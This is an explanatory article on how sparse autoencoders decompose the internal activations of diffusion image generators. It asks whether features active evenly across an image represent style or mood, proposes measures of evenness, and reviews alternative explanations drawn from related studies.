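# Sparse autoencoder features for global style and mood in text-to-image diffusion models

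## How does a sparse autoencoder read the inside of an image generator?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned patterns, drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers first used SAEs mainly on language models and have since applied them to text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written description into a picture by removing noise step by step. Many of the patterns correspond to things that fill part of a picture, such as a face, a plate or a stretch of pavement. Others are active almost evenly over the whole image. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) suggested in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* that these capture artistic style, setting or ambience. Experiments testing this idea have mostly focused on style, and there is much less evidence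 about mood.

### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns from pictures that its makers have deliberately spoiled. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, give the usual recipe. Take a clean image $x_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The preset number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 for a nearly clean image and close to 0 for nearly pure noise. A network called the denoiser receives $x_t$ and the time $t$ and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the actual noise added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the denoiser and removes part of the estimated noise.

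Tinaz and colleagues used 50 denoising steps, while SDXL Turbo, a model built for speed, needs one to four. Coarse structure forms in the early steps and detail in the late ones. Papers number the steps in opposite directions. Tinaz and colleagues count down to 0 at the finished image, while Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, count up from 0 at the noisy end. Using "early", "middle" and "late" instead of step numbers avoids this confusion.

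Most of these models do not work on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the design behind Stable Diffusion, first compress the picture into a smaller grid, run the whole denoising process on that grid, and convert the result back to pixels at the end. With the compression that Peebles and Xie used, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 locations with four numbers at each. (The compressor is also an autoencoder, but it has nothing to do with the sparse kind.)

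The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. Inside the denoiser, each image location produces a query vector, and each text vector produces a key and a value. Rombach and colleagues combine them with the standard attention formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

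The product $QK^T$ scores every location against every piece of text. The softmax turns each location's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the location receives a mix of the values in those proportions. Each location can therefore attend to the relevant parts of the text, as described in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). With a prompt about men and palm trees, one location may draw mostly on "men" and another on "palm", but all of them can also draw on a word like "watercolour".

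Cross-attention alone tends to follow the prompt too loosely, so most systems add classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. When generating, the program runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt $c$ and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

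$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

A larger $w$ increases fidelity but reduces variety. Some papers report $s = 1 + w$ instead and call that the guidance scale. Guidance gives every layer two sets of activations per step. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs on each set and concentrated on the pass with the prompt, because they suspected its features would be closer to human concepts.

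### Two designs of denoiser

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image grid in stages, processes it at its smallest, and enlarges it again. Skip connections carry information from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, bypassing the stages in between. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) counts 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention in SDXL's U-Net. The blocks are named by position, so down.2.1 is in the shrinking half, mid.0 is at the narrowest point, and up.0.1 is in the enlarging half. Each block also contains self-attention, which is the same mechanism as cross-attention except that image locations draw on one another instead of on the text.

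A diffusion transformer (DiT) keeps one resolution throughout instead of using the U-Net's hourglass shape. Peebles and Xie cut the compressed grid into square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and pass the sequence through a stack of blocks. With patches of two by two, the 32 by 32 grid becomes 256 vectors, which their largest model passes through 28 blocks. That model took class labels such as "malamute" rather than sentences. Later versions added text, either by cross-attention or, in the variant called MMDiT, by letting text and image vectors attend to each other while keeping separate parameters for each. *oboro* (2025) dates the dominance of U-Nets to about 2023, and *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) says transformers have replaced them in advanced models. SAE research has been slower to switch, and the main experiments of Tinaz, Surkov, Yeung and their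 respective colleagues all study U-Nets.

In both designs a block does not overwrite what it receives. It computes something and adds it. For the vector at row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, Surkov and colleagues write

$$D^{out}_{ij} = D^{in}_{ij} + \Delta D_{ij}$$

where $\Delta D_{ij}$ is the residual update, the block's output minus its input. They trained their SAEs on these updates, and Tinaz and colleagues followed them. The choice makes sense if the aim is to find out what each block contributes, since the output itself also contains everything that earlier blocks put there.

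### Why the dictionary is larger than the vector

In the blocks that both groups studied, the update at one location is a list of 1,280 numbers. A single number in a network often responds to several unrelated things at once, so we usually can't label one number "fur" and another "sky".

The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so one feature being present looks a little like its neighbours being present. But features that are usually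 absent are rarely present together, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the occasional confusion.

In high-dimensional spaces, allowing a little overlap makes room for far more directions than the pentagon suggests. Surkov and colleagues cite a bound showing that $d$ dimensions can hold at least $\exp(d\varepsilon^2/8)$ unit vectors with no pairwise dot product above $\varepsilon$. For 1,280 dimensions and an overlap of 0.3, that is about 1.8 million directions. If the network uses even a small fraction of them, a dictionary with only 1,280 entries would be too small, so SAE builders give theirs several times as many entries as the vector has numbers.

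All of this assumes that a feature is a direction that can be present to varying degrees. Elhage and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and argue for it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features in real networks have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. An SAE could split such a feature across several entries, and style and mood may be features of this kind.

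### The autoencoder, step by step

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ that is almost entirely zeros, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In the version that Tinaz and colleagues used, the encoder is

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b))\big)$$

First it subtracts a learned offset $b$. Then it multiplies by the matrix $W_{enc}$, which has one row per feature, so that each feature gets a score for how well its row matches the vector. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets all the others to zero. The decoder is simpler still:

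$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i} z_i\, f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is a column of the decoder matrix and has as many numbers as $x$. This is the feature's direction, and $z_i$ is its activation. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is therefore the offset plus at most $k$ directions, each in its own amount. Training adjusts everything to reduce the reconstruction loss

$$L_{rec} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The autoencoder is trained without labeled examples of concepts such as "cartoon" or "beach". People work out what each feature means, if anything, after training.

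The TopK rule comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which adapted an older idea to language models as large as GPT-4. Earlier SAEs encouraged zeros by penalising the sum of the activations. This penalty pushes every activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large, and its weight takes trial and error to set. With TopK, the researcher directly chooses how many features may be active.

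The rule has an unpleasant side effect. A feature that never makes the top $k$ always has activation zero, contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and so receives no signal that could improve it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of the dictionary could go dead in this way. Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the vector that the active features failed to rebuild, and let $\hat{e}$ be an attempt to rebuild that leftover using only the best-scoring dead features. Training then minimises

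$$L = L_{rec} + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

The second term gives the dead features a training signal. Tinaz et al. and Surkov et al. both used 256 dead features at a time and $\alpha = 1/32$, and Surkov et al. ended up with no dead features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the term to dictionaries that span several layers.

Diffusion models add a complication that language models lack, because they run the same layer again at every denoising step. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each step they studied, so feature 1722 at one step has no built-in relation to feature 1722 at another, and researchers have to match features across steps. Surkov and colleagues trained an SAE on a single step and reused it at other steps. Yeung and colleagues trained one SAE on whole sequences of steps, so that each feature can be followed over time.

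### One grid, 256 separate readings

In Tinaz and colleagues' work on Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, a block in the shrinking half of the U-Net produces a 16 by 16 grid of locations at one denoising step. Each location has a vector of 1,280 numbers and corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square of a 512 by 512 pixel picture. The SAE has 5,120 features, four times the length of the vector, and $k$ is 10 or 20.

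The encoder takes the vector from the top left corner, computes 5,120 scores, keeps the 10 highest and sets the rest to zero. It repeats this with the same weights at each of the other 255 locations. The result is a 16 by 16 grid with 5,120 numbers at each location, at most 10 of them above zero. Across the whole grid, at most 2,560 of about 1.3 million entries are active.

Each of the 5,120 features has an activation map, which is a 16 by 16 table of its activations. If a feature scores 4.1 at one location and ranks sixth there, its map shows 4.1. If it scores 1.2 at the neighbouring location and ranks fortieth, the map shows zero because at least ten other features matched better. The feature's pattern may still be present where the map shows zero. Surkov and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image and overlay it in colour, which makes it easy to see that a feature follows,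 for example, the collar of a shirt.

The SAE processes each location separately. Its input is a single vector, with no coordinates, neighbouring vectors or copy of the picture. Shuffling the 256 vectors gives the same 256 codes in the shuffled order. The loss does not reward feature maps for being smooth, covering the image or tracing an object. If a feature is active everywhere, it is because the encoder activated it independently at each of the 256 locations.

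They can come out alike because the denoiser mixes information across the image before the SAE receives anything. Self-attention lets every location draw on every other, and cross-attention gives every location access to the whole prompt, so one vector can hold information about the whole picture. Surkov and colleagues found that a linear classifier could read a vector's row and column from the vector alone, even though SDXL Turbo does not add position codes to its image grid. Accuracy was between 95.6 and 99.4 percent, depending on the block. They tested the blocks' inputs, not the updates. If a vector can hold its position without being given it, it could also hold a fact about the whole image, such as that it is an oil painting.

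An even map, in which a feature is active at every location, is unusual. Ten features are active at each of the 256 locations, which makes 2,560 places for 5,120 features, so the average feature is active at half a location per image. A feature active at all 256 locations fills about 500 times as many places as the average, and leaves only nine places at each location for features that might describe what is there.

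### Reading a feature and adding it

Researchers read a trained SAE's activations to learn when and where a feature is present, and they add the feature's direction to the image generator's activations to learn what the feature does.

To interpret a feature, researchers usually start by ranking many generated images by the feature's average activation over the grid and looking at the top ones. The average doesn't show whether a feature is active across the whole image. An activation of 8 at 32 locations and 0 elsewhere gives the same average as an activation of 1 at all 256, so researchers also need to inspect the activation maps.

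Reading can only establish a correlation. To test for an effect, researchers change the update while the image is forming. In Surkov and colleagues' notation,

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\, f$$

where $f$ is the feature's direction and $A_{ij}$ sets how much of it to add at each location. A negative $A_{ij}$ subtracts it. Someone can draw a region by hand and set $A$ to zero outside it, or make $A$ proportional to the activation map, which strengthens or weakens the feature where it already was. A global intervention adds the direction at every location, whether or not the feature was active there. Tinaz and colleagues used this for style, scaling the amount at each location by the overall size of the SAE's code there. Nothing restricts it to features with even maps. One could add "apple" globally.

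Reading a feature's activation uses a row of the SAE's encoder, while adding the feature uses a column of the decoder, and the two can point in different directions after training. Even when they match, a feature might reliably activate on cartoons without making an image more cartoonish when added.

Both groups add the feature's direction to the original vector rather than raising an activation in the code and decoding the result, because the decoder never rebuilds the original exactly. The original vector is its reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. Decoding an edited code gives $\hat{x} + \beta f$, which loses the information in $e$, whereas adding the direction to the original gives $x + \beta f$, which keeps it. When Surkov and colleagues replaced the updates of down.2.1 with the autoencoder's reconstructions, without changing any activations, the images came out slightly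 different.

Guidance complicates the intervention too, because the researcher can change either of two passes. Suppose that adding a direction shifts the denoiser's output by $\delta$ in either pass. Adding it in both gives $(1+w)\delta - w\delta = \delta$, so guidance does not amplify the direction as it does the prompt. Adding it only in the pass with the prompt gives $(1+w)\delta$, and also subtracting it in the other pass gives $(1+2w)\delta$. The real network is not this linear, but Surkov and colleagues saw the same pattern with a tiger-texture feature in SDXL. Adding the feature to both passes had no visible effect, even at double strength. Adding it only to the pass with the prompt worked, and also subtracting it from the other pass worked best.

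### Three measures

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, so an SAE that always output the average would score zero. For the block in the worked example, at the middle of denoising, Tinaz and colleagues report 37.6 percent with 10 active features and 45.1 percent with 20, so the code misses more than half of the variation in both cases. Surkov and colleagues reach 73.7 percent with 10 features for down.2.1 in one-step SDXL Turbo, using the same grid, vector length and dictionary size. The score doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and still be "completely structure-less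 and uninteresting".

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions that turns both pictures and text into vectors. Researchers use CLIP similarity, which compares these vectors, to check whether an edit brought a picture closer to a description. However, the score for "cartoon" can rise either because the picture is now drawn like a cartoon or because it contains a cartoon character.

LPIPS compares two images by their activations in an image-recognition network instead of pixel by pixel, and identical images score 0. It is used here to check how much of the original image survived. Replacing the down.2.1 updates with their reconstructions, as described above, gave a score of 0.26. LPIPS measures only the size of a change, so repainting a scene and rearranging it can get the same score. Surkov and colleagues therefore plot LPIPS distance from the original image against CLIP similarity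 to the new description, and count an edit as better if it gains more similarity for the same distance.

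## Which features are active across the whole image?

Tinaz and colleagues examined the activation maps of three pictures made with Stable Diffusion 1.4: a street scene, a meal, and a person in a hat and suit. For each picture, they ranked the features by average activation over the grid and showed the maps of the top ten. They did this at several denoising steps and in several blocks. They then sorted the maps into three groups by eye.

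Tinaz and colleagues placed most of the features in a group they called local semantics. Each of these features is active on one thing in the picture, such as the pavement or the plate, and its map roughly matches the shape of that thing. Several features are often active on the same thing. They suggest that, for a bowl of food, one feature might represent "food" and another "round". Context-free features are active only in a fixed place, such as a corner or an edge, whatever the picture shows. The remaining group, labelled "global semantics (style)", is active "more or less uniformly in the image". They found such features at every step and in every block they studied, and hypothesized that these features capture artistic style, setting or ambience.

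A global feature is one whose activation map is roughly even over the whole image. The name describes only the map, not what the feature represents. Tinaz and colleagues included "style" in their label for these features, but they grouped them only by the shape of their maps.

They don't say how many features were global or how even a feature's map had to be for it to count as global. Ten maps at a time from a dictionary of 5,120 features show that some maps are even, but not how common they are. They searched for context-free features by computing which features' activation at each location varied least from picture to picture, but they report no similar statistic for the global ones.

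In their later style experiments, they searched through object labels and top-ranked images to find features that would make pictures look like cartoons or paintings. They did not consider how evenly each feature was active across the image, so these features may or may not belong to the global group.

### How 256 separate readings can agree

The SAE reads one location at a time, so an even map has to come from something that the locations have in common. Suppose we split the update at each location into the average over the grid, $s$, and whatever is left over:

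$$\Delta D_{ij} = s + r_{ij}$$

If $w$ is a feature's row of the encoder matrix, the feature's score at that location is

$$w\cdot(\Delta D_{ij} - b) = w\cdot(s - b) + w\cdot r_{ij}$$

The first term is the same at all 256 locations, so when it is large and the second term is small, the feature gets a similar score at each one.

Attention can supply the part of the update that all locations share. If the word "watercolour" gets a cross-attention weight of about 0.1 at every location, every location receives about a tenth of the same value vector. Self-attention has a similar effect when many locations attend to the same parts of the picture. According to Surkov and colleagues, each block in SDXL Turbo stacks several layers containing both kinds of attention, so shared information can build up before the SAE receives the update. Anything identical in every picture would mostly end up in the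 offset $b$, so a global feature that is active in only some pictures needs a component that is constant within a picture but varies between pictures.

In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) tested how evenly information is spread over an image in DINOv2, an image-recognition transformer trained without labels. They predicted the activations of one image patch from its neighbours, and then from the same number of randomly chosen patches in the same image. The predictions from random patches measure how much information the whole image shares. Predictions from the neighbours were more accurate, so DINOv2 also keeps information that only nearby patches share.

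*Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) tested the spread more directly by keeping a patch identical and changing its surroundings. In a version of DINOv2 with register tokens, which are extra vectors not tied to any image location, the representation of background within about 16 pixels of an object changed 8 to 20 percent more than that of distant background. Without register tokens, the difference nearly disappeared. It is unclear whether a U-Net would behave like either version.

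TopK can make a feature's map uneven even when the shared component is the same at every location. Suppose the shared part gives a feature a score of 5 everywhere and the local part adds or subtracts up to 1. If the tenth-highest score is 3 at every location, the feature is active everywhere, with values between 4 and 6. If a detailed face raises the tenth-highest score to 7 in one area, TopK sets the feature to zero there, leaving a face-shaped hole in the map.

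Mencattini and colleagues found a more general bias against smooth, slowly varying maps. The loss of a standard SAE doesn't depend on how the patches are arranged, so training doesn't favor one feature covering a region over several features covering scattered bits of it. On DINOv2, standard SAEs had too few smooth maps compared with the regions people had marked in the images.

Their alternative splits each code into a smooth part, estimated from the neighbouring patches, and a local part that holds the remainder. It penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part. With TopK and 16 active features per patch, the match between features and marked regions rose from 57.5 to 65.4, on a scale where a classifier trained for the task scores 100, but explained variance fell from 70.4 to 52.4 percent. If SAEs on image generators have the same bias, a property of the whole picture could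 be split among several patchy features. Counting features with even activation maps would then underestimate how much image-wide information the model holds.

### Measuring evenness

The average activation that researchers use to rank features equals a feature's coverage (the share of locations where it is active) multiplied by its average activation at those locations. A feature that is strong in one small area can therefore rank the same as a weak one that is active everywhere.

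The ranking can also leave out global features. A feature with activation 0.1 everywhere averages 0.1, so it ranks below a feature with activation 8 at just four locations, which averages 0.125. Looking only at the top ten features of a picture therefore favours strong global features over weak ones.

Coverage is an improvement, but it ignores how strong the activation is at each location. Dividing the standard deviation over the grid by the mean gives a measure of variation, $V$, which is zero for a perfectly even map. Neither number depends on where the active locations are, so a third measure has to compare neighbours. Mencattini and colleagues' penalty uses squared differences between nearby patches, and a simple version of it, scaled by the size of the activations, is

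$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{neighbours}} (z_p - z_q)^2}{\sum_p z_p^2}$$

where $z_p$ is the activation at location $p$ and the upper sum runs over all pairs that touch horizontally or vertically. The table applies these measures to five invented maps on a 16 by 16 grid.

| Activation map | Average | Coverage | $V$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 in a 4 by 4 square away from the edges, 0 elsewhere | 0.5 | 6.25% | 3.87 | 1.00 |
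| 6.5 in the same square, 0.1 elsewhere | 0.5 | 100% | 3.10 | 0.97 |
| 1 on the left half, 0 on the right | 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 0 in a chequerboard | 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 3.75 |

All five would tie in a ranking by average activation. The third has full coverage, although about four fifths of its activation is in one small square. The last two have the same coverage and variation, so only $R$ distinguishes the smooth half from the chequerboard. A low $R$ alone does not show that a feature is active across the whole image, since a feature that responds to a large object also has a smooth map.

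Coverage also needs a threshold. When Tinaz and colleagues compare maps with the outlines of objects, they rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and count everything above 0.1 as active. Counting everything above a tenth of the map's highest value would cut the coverage of the third map from 100 to 6.25 percent, which seems right. But if the rescaling also subtracts the lowest value, it would understate the coverage of nearly uniform maps, which are the ones this section is about. A map that runs from 5.0 to 5.2 would be stretched to run from 0 to 1, and its lowest locations would count as inactive.

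Classifying a feature takes more than one picture. A grass feature covers all of a close-up of a lawn but only a strip of most landscapes. If the hypothesis is right, an oil painting feature should cover nearly all or none of each picture. Seeing this difference requires computing coverage separately for each picture and then looking at the spread, rather than pooling the pictures first. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), another study of DINOv2, uses entropy to describe how widely a feature's activity spreads over positions, and found low-entropy features that are active only on the left or only at the bottom. High entropy over a pooled set of pictures would not identify global features, because a dog feature would also have high entropy if the dogs appeared in enough different places.

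### The nearest published figures

Surkov and colleagues came close to measuring coverage when they tested whether the down.2.1 features of SDXL Turbo become active on relevant prompts. GPT-4o had captioned each feature from example images. For each feature, they took the 100 prompts closest in meaning to its caption, out of 1.5 million, generated the images, and counted how often the feature was active on more than a given share of the image area.

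| Active on more than | Share of pictures for matching prompts | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of the area | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 10% of the area | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| 30% of the area | 0.27 | 0.001 |

So in about 45 percent of the pictures where a feature was active at all, it covered more than 30 percent of the area. Broad maps are evidently common in this block when the subject suits the feature. But the features differ a lot: the standard deviation of the last figure is 0.30, larger than its average. A feature can also cover 30 percent of an image without being global, since a jacket in a fashion photograph could easily fill that much. Repeating the procedure with a threshold of 90 percent would give a rough count of candidates for global features, but Surkov and colleagues did not go above 30. Caption errors also affect the figures, because a badly captioned feature gets the wrong prompts.

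Work on diffusion transformers has not filled the gap. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 SAEs on two such models and built a searchable index of their features. For each feature, they kept only the most active patch of any image and required such patches from at least 64 images. They use "coverage" to mean how many features have enough of these patches. The index would therefore record a feature active on every patch in the same way as one active on a single patch.

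### Where a feature is active, what it is about and what it changes

A feature can be active across the whole image, describe the whole image, or change the whole image when someone adds it. Some features have one of these properties without another.

Some features describe the whole picture without being active across it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* found features in DINOv2 that are active only on the register tokens. They respond to lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style, properties close to those Tinaz and colleagues had in mind. Their activation maps over the image are blank, so searching that model for style features by looking for even maps would miss them.

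The location of other features is misleading, because they are most active away from the patches that cause the activation. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied CLIP's image encoder and traced each activation back through the network to the patches that caused it. A feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but its activation was caused by spilled pills together with a frowning face. To check the method, they started from a blank image and put patches back in order of importance. The patches found by tracing restored the activation faster than the patches where the feature was most active.

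Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) extended the work in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* and described a feature for "three". It responded to three round objects, to two dogs with a person, and to the digit 3 on a ball. The number of things in a picture is not a property of any one patch, and it was hard to infer from the most active patches.

A feature can also change parts of the picture where it was never active. Surkov and colleagues strengthened features in proportion to their existing maps and measured how much the pixels changed, on a scale from 0 to 765. For down.2.1, at a strength of 5, the average change was 101 inside the active area and 79 where the feature had been zero. For up.0.1, the averages were 69 and 22. (The caption of their table names the two areas in the opposite order, but the text fits only this reading.) In down.2.1, strengthening a feature on part of the grid changed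 the rest of the picture almost as much, presumably because later layers spread the change. The comparison requires locations with zero activation, so it excludes features that are active everywhere.

In the remaining case, a feature is active everywhere but has nothing to do with the picture as a whole. This can easily happen when a texture, such as the lawn, fills the frame and gives an even map. A feature that merely helps the SAE reduce its error could also give an even map.

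### Counting and separating features in recognition models

Han and colleagues also checked the first 100 SAE features in each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 by hand and marked as non-local those whose most active patches didn't match the evidence. The few non-local features before layer 9 were active only on the class token, an extra vector the network uses to summarize the image. The share of non-local features then rose, reaching about 14 percent at layer 22. With 100 features per layer, the margin of error around that figure spans roughly 8 to 22 percent, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the marking is subjective.

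The figure suggests that the position of a feature's activity becomes a less reliable guide to its meaning in later layers, after attention has mixed information across the image more thoroughly. It is not an estimate of how many features are global in the sense used here. For example, a feature that is active on every patch of an oil painting because every patch has brushstrokes would count as local, since its activity matches its evidence. The tracing method would also be useful for image generators, where it would have to follow the evidence back to the words of the prompt as well as to the image. It could then distinguish a feature that is active everywhere because the prompt contains "watercolour" from one that responds to something in the partly generated image.

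Instead of searching a single dictionary for global features, one can train a separate dictionary for them. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for recognition models. One SAE reads the patch vectors and another reads a single vector for the whole image. After training the two independently, they freeze both and learn a table of links,

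$$z_G \approx \text{ReLU}(C\,\bar{z}_L + b)$$

where $z_G$ holds the image-level activations, $\bar{z}_L$ the patch-level activations pooled over the image, and $C$ the strength of each link. Most entries of $C$ are zero and none is negative, so each image-level feature is tied to a handful of local ones. In a last stage they alternate between adjusting the patch-level SAE and adjusting the links.

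One test of the links used pictures with labelled parts, where a bird, for example, should connect to a wing and a tail. With one type of SAE, the links scored 0.89 out of 1 for agreement with the labels, against 0.71 for counting which features occur together. With TopK, the gap was smaller, 0.75 against 0.70. Objects are easier to test than style, because a mood such as "gloomy" has no established list of parts.

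The U-Nets in Stable Diffusion and SDXL have no class token to provide an image-level vector. The closest substitute might be the average update $s$. An SAE trained on $s$ would produce image-level features without anyone having to judge whether a map is even, but it would also pick up any large object that dominates the average.

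## What else could a feature that is active everywhere be doing?

A feature can be active at every location for reasons unrelated to style. It may reduce the SAE's error without representing anything in the picture, approximate the average activation, mark the denoising step, or have arisen by chance in one training run. A model may also represent style without any feature being evenly active across the image. Researchers have tested little of this on image generators. Much of the evidence comes from language models, where the SAE reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of one location.

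### Filler

The main reason to suspect that a feature active everywhere is filler comes from context-free features, which are active only in a corner or along an edge. Tinaz and colleagues found them at both the first and the last denoising step, and the pictures that activated them most strongly typically had no subject or visual detail in common. They suspect that these features are an artifact of training. TopK lets $k$ features be active at each location without penalty. Where fewer than $k$ useful features match, training can fill the remaining slots with directions that slightly reduce the error whatever the picture shows. Such a direction could be active across the whole grid just as easily as in one corner.

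In Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs, doubling the number of slots, $k$, from 10 to 20 raised explained variance by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the block and the step. Extra slots would hardly have helped if many of the first ten had been unused, so ten were usually too few, although a patch of blank sky may still have needed fewer.

Even the corner features might record position, since Surkov and colleagues could read a location's row and column from the activations entering SDXL Turbo's blocks. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that some language model features similarly track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.

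Adding a style feature should push pictures towards the look that its top-ranked images share, whereas filler has no shared look, so there is no reason to expect it to push them towards any particular style. When Tinaz and colleagues added three features at the middle step, using 1,000 prompts, CLIP similarity to each feature's own descriptive words rose in 88 to 96 percent of the pictures. This is good evidence that those three features are not filler, but they may not have even maps, and Tinaz and colleagues didn't compare them with random directions of the same length. That comparison matters because the measure is lenient. At the last step, it gave the cartoon feature an 85 percent success rate, although they saw only minor changes in texture.

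### The average activation

Let $\mu$ be the average update over all locations in all training pictures. A feature's score then splits into a fixed part and a part that depends on the input:

$$w\cdot(x-b) = w\cdot(\mu-b) + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

If the offset $b$ equals $\mu$, the fixed part is zero. Otherwise, a feature whose encoder row points strongly along $\mu-b$ gets a high score at every location of every picture, and a feature pointing the opposite way may never be active.

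Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied activations in which a few numbers are large and nearly constant. They call these numbers activation outliers and measure their severity with

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each number in the vector. When $\gamma$ is high, most features are either always active or never active before training even begins. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, $\gamma$ closely predicted the share of features that were dead at the start, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for those that never made the top $k$.

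The problem would go away if the offset learned $\mu$ during training, but in practice the features learn it first. A small change to an encoder weight has a large effect because it is multiplied by a large input, whereas a change to the offset is only added. Once the features reproduce the average, little error remains to train the offset. On artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, the offset had covered only 50 to 70 percent of $\mu$ after two million training steps.

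This also happens in image generators. When Simon and colleagues trained an SAE on a late layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer, the offset had captured less than 0.3 percent of the average after 100,000 steps. Centring remedies this by starting the offset at the mean or median of the activations. For one type of SAE trained on that model, it cut the share of dead features from 67.7 percent to zero. Xu and colleagues also found that centred SAEs used a larger share of their features in every matched comparison. One of their uncentred SAEs explained 99.97 percent of the variance while using only 1.5 percent of its features.

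These results show that centring affects which features an SAE uses, but not that global features represent the average activation, because both groups counted unused features rather than features with even activation maps. Both groups also trained their SAEs on block outputs, whereas Tinaz and colleagues used residual updates, which may have a smaller constant part.

Tinaz and colleagues' training was short, however. If each of their batches held 4,096 single vectors, 200,000 prompts would give about 12,500 training steps for a 16 by 16 block and 3,125 for the 8 by 8 block in the middle of the U-Net. In Simon and colleagues' artificial data, the offset took about 200,000 steps to reach the average even when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. The two set-ups are too different to compare directly, and Tinaz and colleagues don't say whether they started the offset at the average. Still, their offset may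 not have absorbed everything constant.

The simplest check is to count the pictures in which a feature is active. A feature that stands in for the average should be active in nearly all of them, while a cartoon feature should be active only in cartoons. Measuring the angle between the feature's direction and $\mu$ would also help.

Vector length is a related problem. Doubling the length of $x-b$ doubles every feature's score but leaves the order of the features unchanged, so length affects how strongly features are active but not which ones are active. A picture might therefore rank highest for a feature simply because its vectors are long. Dividing each activation by the length of $x-b$ would remove this effect.

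### Dense features in language models

Language-model researchers call a feature dense if it is active on a large share of all tokens, and Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 10 percent. A global feature isn't necessarily dense. For example, a cartoon feature that covers every location in 2 percent of pictures is global, but it is active at only 2 percent of all locations, so it isn't dense. Research on dense features is most relevant to global features that are active in many pictures.

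Some researchers had regarded dense features as a fault and tried to train them away. Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training creates them. They removed the directions spanned by dense features from the activations of one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new SAE did learn dense features. So dense features reflect something in the model's activations, but they could still be a stand-in for the average, which is also in the activations.

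Sun and colleagues identified several roles for dense features. Some affect how certain the model is about its next word, and others separate nouns, verbs and other content words from words such as "the". Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. In an image generator, a pair of opposite global features might, for example, represent a scale from dark to bright.

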